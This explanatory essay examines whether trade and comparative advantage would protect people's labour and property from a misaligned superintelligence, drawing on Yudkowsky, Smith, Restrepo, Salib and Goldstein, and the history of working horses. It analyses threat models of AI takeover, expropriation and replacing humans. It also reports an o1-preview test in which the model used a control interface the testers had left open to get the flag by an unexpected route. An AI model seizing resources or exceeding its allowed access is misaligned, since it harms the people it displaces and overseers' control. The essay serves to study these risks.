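# Would human labour and property be worth anything after an AI takeover, and would trade protect people?

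## What the question asks and the economics it needs

For more than fifteen years, writers on artificial intelligence have argued about whether a very capable AI would have an economic reason to let people live and keep their property. They have two kinds of AI in mind, neither of which exists yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could do all the work people do, including physical work, given enough computing power and machines. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at every task that matters for work, planning and conflict. The worry is about misaligned AI, whose goals give little or no weight to human welfare, and about a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world's resources and institutions and people can no longer enforce their claims.

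The argument usually starts when someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, and someone else answers, "We don't trade with ants". The reasoning is that ants have nothing people need, and that people could take it if they did. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) describes this exchange and argues that the answer is mostly wrong, even about ants. A colony could clean the inside of a pipe or clear the crumbs from a cafeteria floor, and she roughly estimates that paying a million ants for the work would cost about five dollars a day. Nobody hires them because nobody can explain the job to them. AI systems can talk to people, so that obstacle goes away. She grants, though, that AI will probably come to do everything people do, and people would then have less to offer it than ants could offer people.

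### Three meanings of "worthless"

"Human work would be worthless" can mean that its price is zero, that its wage does not buy enough to live on, or that the worker costs more than the work brings in. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

In a competitive market, a worker's wage is set by their marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If ten packers in a warehouse send out 500 parcels an hour and an eleventh raises that to 540, the eleventh packer's marginal product is 40 parcels an hour. An employer who offers much less than those 40 parcels are worth loses the packer to a rival, and one who offers more loses money. The wage would be exactly zero only if the extra packer added nothing or a machine did the same job for free. Machines run on compute, the computing power available to AI systems, and compute has a price, so a wage of exactly zero is a strong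 claim. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the weaker claim that the wage would approach zero if AI labour became cheap enough and extra AI workers easy enough to add.

A wage can be above zero and still fall below subsistence, the cost of the food, energy and space a person needs to stay alive. No law of economics keeps wages above that level. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not work that would feed him. The author agreed, and rested the case for high wages on history and on likely demand for human services. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today and 78 per cent cannot afford a healthy diet. Those figures measure what people can buy with all their income, not just wages, but they show that a working market can leave people hungry.

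Negative value is something else again. A person has negative value to an AI when the person's presence costs it more than the person brings. The cost here is mostly opportunity cost: what a resource would have produced in its best other use. A field that feeds a family could hold solar panels instead. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a first rule for when a powerful agent would take a person's property, which comes to

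V − C > H,

where V is the value of the property to the taker, C the cost of taking it, and H the value of whatever the person would have produced with it. Put in some invented numbers. If V is 100, C is 20 and H is 30, taking yields 80 and leaving the person alone yields 30. Raise C to 80 and taking yields only 20, so the person keeps the field. The person's work is worth 30 in both cases. What changed is how hard the property is to seize. The same post goes on to call the rule too simple, because it pictures one AI facing one person and leaves out what law does among many agents.

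So someone can earn a good wage and still have negative value, if the land under their workshop is worth more than what the workshop produces. A hermit may earn nothing without having negative value, if no machine can use the land the hermit lives on.

### Labour, property and survival

People who lose their wages can still keep their property, as retirees do. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares mainly that the neighbours respect property rights. In Hanson's account, people and robots trade as partners at first, but later human skills earn little and people live on what they own. He thinks their "retirement income" could still buy a comfortable place in a very rich world if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among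 themselves.

People can also lose their property while their labour keeps its value, as when a conqueror takes the land and keeps the inhabitants working on it for his own benefit. People with neither wages nor property can still survive if others keep paying to support them, as happens now through state pensions and disability allowances.

Still, the three are not independent. Expropriation is the taking of property without the owner's consent or payment, whether by force or by a change in the rules. A person who earns a living wage can survive it, but a person whose wage has fallen below subsistence would need someone else's help. People therefore depend more on secure property as wages fall.

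### Before a takeover and after it

The idea that trade would protect people can apply before or after a takeover. Before one, courts and governments still enforce human claims, and the hope is that trade removes the motive for a takeover. Afterwards nobody enforces those claims, so the hope has to be that an AI in full control would find exchange more profitable than seizure.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is about the period before a takeover. Salib and Goldstein model people and AGI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. Under present law an AI system is its company's property, and a company would gladly replace an AGI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. An AGI that expects this has reason to resist, and its resistance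 gives people more reason to shut it down. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. People might then offer compute in return for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would leave both sides somewhat richer, and with many more trades in prospect, both would gain more from keeping the peace than from winning a conflict.

Salib and Goldstein propose bargains that are each small enough for a court to enforce, rather than a contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other. If one side broke that contract, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". Economists call this a commitment problem, because nobody can make a promise binding once breaking it becomes profitable. The scheme therefore needs working courts, and it needs people to have something an AI would buy. They defend the second assumption partly by appeal to comparative advantage.

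A small game in Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows what changes between the two moments. A superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare needs zinc, and people own the zinc. If it buys, its payoff is E. If it steals and nobody punishes it, it gets S. If it steals and people punish it, by fines or by cutting its electricity, say, it loses P. Thompson assumes

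S > E > −P.

As long as the AI expects punishment, it compares E with −P and buys the zinc. The threat has to be believable, and in a single round people will carry it out only if punishing the AI is less bad for them than losing the zinc. After a takeover people can no longer punish the AI, so it compares S with E and steals. Thompson's argument starts here and goes on to look for other restraints that might work once punishment has failed, but this first step already puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects trade to survive a takeover to say what would replace punishment.

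### Comparative advantage

Nearly all of this relies on comparative advantage, an economic idea that David Ricardo formalised in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would, even if it is worse at making everything. Econlib, an economics site, illustrated this in May 2026 with a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who does every job faster than the apprentice. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because the master would have to stop weaving to do it.

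The worked example most relevant to the AI dispute comes from Yudkowsky, a critic of the trade argument, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In it, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
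| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But it could make 22.5 buns in the six hours it takes to make ten hot dogs, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. It makes 45 of them in 45 hours and trades 15 to Freedonia for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and trade saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

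Those savings are the gains from trade, and their division depends on the price. Yudkowsky's countries trade two buns for a hot dog, but any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns would leave both better off. At 1.6 buns, Freedonia would save 2.6 hours and Sylvania only one. The theorem guarantees a gain but doesn't determine how it is shared. That is settled by bargaining, which depends heavily on each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if they reach no agreement. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the poorer country any minimum income. Trade leaves Sylvania better off than it would be alone, but if its people would starve without trade, they may still starve with it.

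Trade can benefit both sides even when one is far better at producing everything. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. The AI is therefore two thousand times more efficient at hamburgers and five hundred times more efficient at videos. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

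### What the theorem takes for granted

In the same example, the trade saves the AI 10 joules. If the AI could seize the 10,000 joules that the person was going to use to make the video, it could make 500 videos. Ricardo's arithmetic is correct, but it compares trade only with no trade and leaves out seizure.

The theorem of comparative advantage relies on three assumptions that rule out seizure: both parties continue to exist whatever happens, each owns its inputs, above all its own labour, and neither can seize what the other has. Yudkowsky stresses the first, since the number of horses fell once engines replaced them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* relates all three to the baseline against which gains from trade are measured. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine by itself, and Portugal needs 170. Either can refuse a bad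 deal and make both goods itself, so self-sufficiency is its outside option. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the dictator would still assign cloth and wine by comparative advantage, because that yields the most output, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the Portuguese benefit. That would depend on what the dictator wants, and their outside option would be death.

In practice, trade is also worthwhile only if it saves more time and resources than the exchange itself uses. An AI that thinks far faster than people might lose more by explaining a task to a person and waiting for the result than by doing the task itself.

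A large difference in power does not necessarily rule out trade. A commenter on Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI* observes that people would happily supply mosquitoes with stored blood if they stopped biting, and that the deal fails because mosquitoes cannot make agreements, not because they are weak. For this commenter, the choice between trade and killing depends on which achieves the goal with fewer resources, and better technology may make both easier. The reply in the same discussion is that a superintelligence would have to kill people only once and could then keep their energy and space permanently. Trade and seizure can also happen together. European colonists took most of Native Americans' land while also trading with them. Another commenter notes that this trade, in furs and deerskins, was widespread and that Massachusetts at times accepted Native Americans' wampum as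 legal currency.

People have argued over these assumptions since forum exchanges around 2010. One side held that a sufficiently clever AI would understand comparative advantage and so would trade with people. The other replied that an AI able to turn people into something more productive would compare trading with them to converting them, not to leaving them alone. Surveys of AI risk in the following years repeated this reply and added that technical progress can push wages below survival level. The economics writer Noah Smith later argued that it was possible and perhaps likely that most people would keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objected that he had taken a simple model too far from the conditions it was built for. When Seb Krier of Google DeepMind made an online tool to illustrate the theorem of comparative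 advantage with human and AI workers, Lermen objected that the theorem does not apply. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argued that it does apply but matters little, since wages can go to zero regardless. Formal models followed in 2025 and 2026. Thompson models an AI that chooses between trading and stealing, and Salib and Goldstein ask how law could make trade the better choice for both sides. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) finds that, even without theft, weaker agents in equilibrium do not take up the products of much more powerful ones and so get no economic benefit from them.

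## The case that people would cost more than they are worth

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case in the essay with the hot dogs and buns example. He wrote it for Twitter in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished it. He was answering a claim common among "e/accs" (people who want AI development to go faster) that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big.

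### The sunlight and the cookie

Suppose a superintelligence builds a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and absorbs all its light. The collectors give off waste heat, so Earth would get infrared radiation but no daylight unless the builder left a hole in the shell. The hole would cost the builder whatever share of the sunlight falls on Earth. Earth catches light over a disc of radius r, about 6.4 million metres. By the time the light reaches Earth, at a distance d of about 150 billion metres, it has spread over a whole sphere. The share is therefore

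πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky applies that fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and gets about $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't, because he has no reason to. In an afterword, Yudkowsky says he is claiming only that a powerful mind won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, not that Arnault is mean. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, because Arnault's whole fortune would pay for about 2.2 billion $77 projects, and there are far more than that to choose from.

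The size of the Solar System has very little effect on whether an AI would keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so with the energy available on Earth, and having much more energy elsewhere in the Solar System would not change the decision of one that didn't. This argument does not cover an AI that cares about people slightly, a case Yudkowsky was not addressing here.

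Yudkowsky compares buying the sunlight to trying to raise $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he will pay $77 only if nobody sells him one for less. Similarly, an AI that can make something itself would not give up more for it than making it takes. In the earlier cat video example, the AI needs 20 joules to make a video and a person needs 10,000, so the AI would never give a person more than 20 joules for one. Both sides can still gain if the person already has the energy. But if the person has to buy it from the AI, selling the video covers at most one five-hundredth of the energy used to make it.

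### What else the sunlight could produce

The essay's central claim is that people would be worth the sunlight and land they use only if they could turn them into more of what the AI values than the AI could. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that they can, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be "rather odd" if they could. If they can't, they have negative value to the AI, even if they hand over everything they make and eat nothing.

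How much better an AI would be at using sunlight can only be guessed. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* took "$77 of sunlight" literally, as enough light for ordinary solar panels to generate $77 of electricity over 25 years at four cents a kilowatt-hour. The commenter supposed that a superintelligence could triple the output with better panels, raise it ten to fifteen times by putting them in space, and grow more than ten times as much food per unit of area in indoor farms run by robots. These multiples are rough estimates because nobody has built these things at scale, but all of them would have to be badly wrong for people to be a better use of the sunlight.

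Another commenter in that discussion replied that the answer should depend on the AI's own opportunity cost. If its attention has much better uses, it might gain by leaving some sunlight to people and buying what they make, even though it could make more from the same light. This argument would hold if the AI's attention were scarce and sunlight plentiful. But a system that can copy itself can get more attention by running more copies, which need energy and hardware. Once it has plenty of hardware, it runs short of energy, some of which people would be using. The argument is stronger early on, when chips and robots are still scarce and a person's labour might be worth more to the AI than the sunlight needed to feed them.

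The claim is also weaker for anything an AI might value because a person made it, since the AI couldn't make a substitute itself. The sunlight argument doesn't rule out such a taste, but it gives no reason to expect one.

### What happened to the horses

Yudkowsky's example is the horse, which people stopped feeding once its work was worth less than its hay. The figures that writers on AI usually repeat come from the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006). Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways came, and had fallen below two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine spread. He observes that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed in work, but it "did not pay their feed", let alone the cost of breeding replacements.

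He was answering economists' standard reassurance that machines would always leave workers some positive wage, which he accepted but thought of little practical use.

Clark took his figures from a 1976 article by F. M. L. Thompson. They are hard to reconcile with the introduction to the same draft of his book, where he writes that Britain employed about a million horses in the early nineteenth century and that most of them had gone a hundred years later. The later chapter puts the peak around the early twentieth century. Its figures are the better ones to use because it gives a source and the introduction doesn't. The fall was larger in the United States. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it at 85 per cent from the peak to 1960, while a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives figures that imply 78 per cent, from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5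 million in 1959.

Horses had a comparative advantage too, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why it didn't save them. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of hauling if the horse does it and 10 if the tractor does, so the horse should plough. A farmer with three acres to plough and no horse has enough tractor time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If a horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse is worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer, twice what it could haul. If the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the cost of keeping the horse, the farmer does better without it.

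Cheaper feed didn't keep tractors from replacing horses either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. In the discussion under the example, the author suggested that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, probably did not fall with it. A commenter added that horses may also have become less productive, because people rebuilt roads and towns for cars. Human workers could likewise become less productive without becoming less able. Someone whose job is mostly dealing with colleagues may get less done once nearly all of them are AIs.

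Workers have kept finding employment despite new technology, but so did horses until about 1900. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that technology might do to workers what it had done to horses. Unemployment in the United States passed 10 per cent in 1982, which seemed to support him, but it then fell, and most economists now dismiss the analogy. Horses, too, stayed in demand through earlier changes in transport. Canals let one horse pull about 50 times as much as it could on a road, and freight traffic grew. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, but people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and horse employment in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horse employment collapsed only when one technology could replace horses at nearly everything.

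Workers so far have been in the position of horses before 1900. Clark thought even unskilled people had kept well-paid jobs partly because machines lacked their dexterity and their feel for other people's moods. He warned that cheaper computing might take away both advantages. AGI would by definition have both abilities, so the long record of people keeping their jobs alongside machines that lacked them is weak evidence about what would happen after AGI arrives.

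### A better trading partner

The farmer had to choose between a horse and a tractor that already existed, but an AI might build the replacement for people out of what they were using. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this replacement argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey first published as a technical report in 2013. They grant that an AI might gain by trading with people, but argue that expecting it to keep people alive for that reason assumes it lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner. They point out that people already remove species of low economic value to make room for more people, for instance by clearing a forest to build houses.

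One can put the choice in symbols. Let h be what the AI gains each year by trading with people, m what it would gain from a replacement that used the same land and energy, and c the one-off cost of removing the people and building the replacement. Over T years, replacement pays if

(m − h)T > c.

With h at 1, m at 10 and c at 900, replacement pays for itself in a hundred years. A human government would be unlikely to plan that far ahead, but an AI might expect to last for millions of years, and over that time even a small difference between m and h would cover a very large c. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that an AI with a longer future in view would be willing to rebel at worse odds. The formula ignores impatience, and an AI that cared mainly about the next ten years would tolerate people for longer. The formula also assumes that the AI survives the attempt,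 which is much safer to assume after a takeover than before one.

The same post explains why countries seldom treat each other this way. Most of the value of a conquered country lies in its people and infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild and bring under control. Most governments can't or don't plan over very long periods. One country also doesn't usually have an absolute advantage in everything, least of all an extreme one. An AI that could copy trained workers as software would not have to wait twenty years for a new generation to grow up. It would still need machines and power stations for the copies, so c would not be zero.

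### Where people differ from horses

Horses never agreed to work for their owners and could not leave. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* therefore concludes that the theorem of comparative advantage never applied to them, so what happened to horses was not a failure of the theorem. People own themselves, and many also own property. Brynjolfsson and McAfee rest part of their answer in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Foreign Affairs) on this difference. They observe that people can own capital, which horses cannot, and can vote for policies to stop themselves becoming irrelevant, a passage the economist Brad DeLong highlighted in *Must-Read* (2015). They also admit that the ownership of capital is very uneven. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) asks what would happen to people without property if human workers, like horses, were no longer worth their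 upkeep.

A horse that owned its pasture could have kept grazing after the tractor arrived, if somebody enforced its title. After a takeover, people couldn't enforce their titles and would keep only what the AI left them, which would put them much closer to the position of real horses, which owned nothing. So the reply about ownership has force before a takeover, but afterwards it depends on whether the AI has some other reason to respect property.

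Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, a sequel to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, adds two economic differences between people and horses. He argues that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, while AI will be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others, which leaves people room to specialise. He also argues that people can use new technology to produce more, while horses can't. The history of the horse doesn't fit either point very well. Early tractors were a poor substitute for horses in many kinds of farm work, and as late as 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. That slowed the horse's decline but didn't prevent it. Canals, meanwhile, were a new technology that made horses far more productive. Tabarrok's argument also relies on people owning the AIs and spending the proceeds on what other people make, which a takeover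 would end. He doesn't claim that his argument is a proof, and he says it could fail if robots with human-like intelligence were available at a moderate price.

The decline of farm horses was also gentler than Yudkowsky's talk of glue factories suggests. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent. That share later rose but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying machines, in part because they were fond of them. The United States now has about 6.65 million horses, and most of the jobs they still do, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse. This offers some comfort, but it depends on people's affection for horses and enjoyment of them. A misaligned AI, as defined here, would have little or no such feeling for people.

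### How much energy an AI would want

The argument so far assumes that an AI will always have a use for more energy. If every superintelligence stopped at a few gigawatts, nobody would build a Dyson shell and Earth could keep its sunlight. Yudkowsky states this assumption and gives several reasons for it.

The simplest reason to expect that AIs won't be easygoing is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, a competitor would carry on. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing system could.

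He also cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The model had to break into a computer and read hidden text, called a flag, but a fault kept the target computer from starting. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open. It used this interface to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag. Yudkowsky thinks such persistence comes with skill at solving hard problems, because training on them rewards a model for noticing errors and trying another route. Building a model that did this only when its makers approved would take extra work. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish contests every pawn without having any feelings about pawns.

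These examples are good evidence that capable systems pursue their goals hard and by unexpected routes. But those goals could be completed, since the model needed only one flag and a game of chess ends. An AI would want all the sunlight only if it had a goal that more energy would always help it achieve.

Yudkowsky has two technical arguments that an AI would have a use for every extra unit of energy. The first is that training might leave it with a hundred different goals, and only one of them needs to lack an upper limit. Limits on space, time and effort are extra parts in a goal, and he sees no reason for training to add them to all hundred. The second is that an AI content with a good-enough result could get it by building a successor that wants the best possible result, so moderation might not last. The first argument seems stronger, though it depends on a guess about what training produces.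 The second shows that a moderate AI could build such a successor, but not that it would, and it might well see the successor as a threat. Sotala and Yampolskiy, drawing on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, add that extra resources help with nearly any goal. An AI with a limited goal might still want more of them to protect what it had achieved.

Yudkowsky argues that although most people seem content with modest lives, this is weak evidence about what they would do with the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them. He adds that one ambitious AI among many easygoing ones might be enough to endanger people, just as some people retire after earning a million dollars but Elon Musk did not. This holds only if the easygoing AIs can't or won't stop the ambitious one, and he gives no argument for this in the essay.

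However, an AI could be dangerous even if it wanted only limited resources. Its first factories and power stations would probably be on Earth and use land and energy that people already use, so it could take what people need to live even if it would have stopped far short of building a Dyson shell around the sun. If it stopped at a few gigawatts, people could spare the energy, since that is the output of a few large power stations.

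## The case that human work would keep a price

Writers who expect human work to keep a price usually start with compute, whereas Yudkowsky compares people with whatever else an AI could do with their land and energy. An AI would never have enough compute to do everything at once, and people use none when they work with their own brains and muscles. A person who does a job saves the compute the job would have taken, and the AI or its owner might pay for that.

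### Keeping AI for its best uses

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gave the best-known version of this argument. In his example, an AI can use a unit of compute to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 by seeing the patient. Using the compute on the patient would produce $1,000 less than using it on engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at seeing patients. Smith thinks such work could pay well. If AI raised output to $10 million per person, he writes, rich people would not hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

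Technologists often tell him that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that a richer society also finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else keeps rising "without limit".

The argument holds only if AI is limited by a shortage that doesn't also limit people. A chip shortage meets that condition, but an energy shortage doesn't, because people need energy too. Smith accepts that if the owners of AI could turn energy into compute cheaply and on any scale, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He cites two similar market outcomes. Farms take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and the growing of cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. He suggests that chips could remain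 the tighter limit on AI, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have not changed much.

Steve Newman, who wrote *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, questioned this in March 2024, in emails that he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth. Compute is limited at any given moment, but the overlord could raise the limit by putting solar panels on farmland, building robots from materials used to maintain houses, and diverting electricity from people's lights to construction sites. Newman could not see why the overlord would slow this down to keep people alive. Smith agreed that an economy would not stop building chip factories because they became more expensive. They agreed that comparative advantage protects workers if nature or a government limits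 how fast resources can become AI, for instance through a cap on the energy that data centres may use. They also agreed that with neither such a limit nor some sharing of wealth, many people could become destitute once AI could do everything they do.

When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he moved this condition to the front. He now describes the economic danger as AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he wants laws to prevent it. So the best-known version of the argument needs either a lasting natural shortage of compute or a government strong enough to restrain AI. Smith also assumes throughout that people own the AI. He worries that AI might demand ownership of its own means of production, and he does not claim that his argument would hold in that case.

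*AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a similar case from history. The incomes of the least skilled workers rose over the past three centuries, even though population growth, cities and better transport put them into competition with many millions of people who were better than them at every job. The post argues that this happened because skilled people face limits too, since someone working on an assembly line can't also be teaching at a university. It argues that AIs would also face limits, and so would leave some work to people. The post adds that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of national income for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800.

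In his sequel, Tabarrok withdrew part of this argument, and now says that comparative advantage was not the main reason wages rose. Instead, technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers. He was replying to a simple wage model by Matthew Barnett, in which a large influx of AI workers lowers wages. The new explanation seems better but is less reassuring, because AI workers could multiply much faster than people. Labour's steady share of income doesn't settle much either. Machines have so far always left people some essential work that nothing else could do, and the dispute is about what happens when they no longer do.

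### What a worker is worth in compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025, has worked out that case. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, supposes that either people or computers can do every kind of work. The amount of any one kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

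where L is the labour that people put into it, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 5, five units of compute do what one person does.

In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, though it might still be very large. For example, patients might prefer a human therapist, but Restrepo thinks that, with enough compute, an AI that knew a patient perfectly, never tired and was always available could make up for the missing human touch. Whether anyone would use that much compute for therapy is a separate question. He also assumes that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

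Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more of it, or unless the value of an extra unit rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality and the work of judges as examples, and thinks academic economics may be another.

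His first result is that compute ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people saw all the patients, as in Smith's example. Each time the stock of compute doubled, the amount of engineering would double and the number of appointments would stay the same. If medicine is a bottleneck, appointments would become more and more valuable compared with engineering, until it became worthwhile to use some of the compute for medicine as well.

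This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, though people often take the theorem to mean that each side should specialise completely. In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, because the small country can't supply enough of either, and the large country's costs then set the relative price of the goods. In Restrepo's economy, AI is the large country. People still specialise, but the price of their work depends on what it would cost to have AI do it.

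At the value Smith's example gives compute, a human doctor's hourly wage can rise from $200 to $400 as patients get richer. She does a fifth of what the AI does in an hour, so replacing her takes a fifth of a unit of compute. A whole unit earns $2,000 in engineering, so a fifth is worth $400. Above that wage, moving compute into medicine is cheaper than paying her. For her to earn the $2,000 that Smith imagines for an appointment, the value of compute would have to rise fivefold.

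In Restrepo's basic model, the opportunity cost of AI falls instead of rising. Once the software has stopped improving, each extra unit of compute goes to a use no more valuable than the last, and the value of a unit falls towards a constant, A. The economy gets richer because it has more compute, not because each unit is worth more. Restrepo and Smith can't both be right on this point, and Smith gives no model in which the opportunity cost rises forever.

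When compute does all the bottleneck work, total output Y approaches

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU × H) + N.

Here Q is all the compute in the economy and H is the number of people with a given skill. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace one of these people at the task of theirs that is hardest for a computer, because doing that task saves the most compute. The sum covers everyone whose best task is one that AI also does. N is the contribution of everyone else, whose best task is supplementary work that nobody has automated. It can never exceed the value of the compute that would replace them.

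Before AGI, more machines make a worker more productive, as a better plough does for a farmer. In the formula, people and compute are simply added together. Each worker counts as a fixed amount of extra compute, so further chips do nothing for them. A worker's wage settles at

A × CEU,

or below it for those in supplementary work. Compute stays out of their jobs only because enough people already do them to keep the pay low.

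In an invented example, an economy has ten people and two tasks, and its output is the square root of the two task amounts multiplied together. Replacing a person takes one unit of compute at the first task and four at the second. Before AGI, five people do each task and everyone earns 0.5. After AGI, all ten do the second task, where they save the most compute. A, the output added by one more unit of compute, is 0.25, so each person saves four units and earns 1.

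| Compute | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AGI) | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 260 | 10 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2,510 | 10 | 0.4% |

Wages double and then stay where they are, however much compute the economy adds.

Restrepo also considers a version of the model in which AI does scientific research. Wages can keep growing in that version because new knowledge makes everything more productive, including human work. If compute grows at rate g, knowledge grows at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equations imply that wages grow at the same rate as knowledge, while output grows at g + g/β. With compute growing by 30 per cent a year and β equal to 3, wages would rise by 10 per cent a year and output by 40 per cent. This makes something like Smith's well-paid doctor possible again, though workers' share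 of income still shrinks towards zero.

### How small the workers' share could get

Labour's share of income can be no larger than the share of total computing power, brains included, that people provide. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ for eight billion people. The highest long-run estimate of computing power he cites is 10⁵⁴ operations a second. At that level, even the larger human figure would give workers less than one part in 10²⁶ of income.

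Today the proportions are reversed, and people still have more than 99 per cent of the world's computing power, measured in operations a second. Restrepo puts the current capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second, using a source from 2023. *Largest AI Data Center*, a more recent analysis, gives 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The research institute Epoch AI, in its data on *AI chip sales*, defines this unit as the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, counted in 8-bit operations. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ of those a second, so the total is roughly 4 × 10²², or forty times Restrepo's figure. This is a generous count, because 8-bit arithmetic is less precise than most scientific computing. Together, these chips match the brains of 40 million people if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 40,000 people if it performs 10¹⁸.

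That could change within a working lifetime. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the computing power of eight billion human brains in about five years on the low estimate of a brain's computing power, or about eleven on the high one. About four years after that, human brains would make up 1 per cent of the combined total.

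These dates don't predict when AGI will arrive, and the formula for wages applies only after it arrives. CEU also depends on how efficient the software is, so a brain's raw speed is a poor guide to it. Better software doesn't necessarily hurt workers. If it halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would be worth twice as much and wages would not change. Workers lose when software improves faster at their own best task than at everything else.

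### The zone without AGI

A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo proves that if an economy starts with no compute and then moves to AGI, total wages never fall below their starting level.

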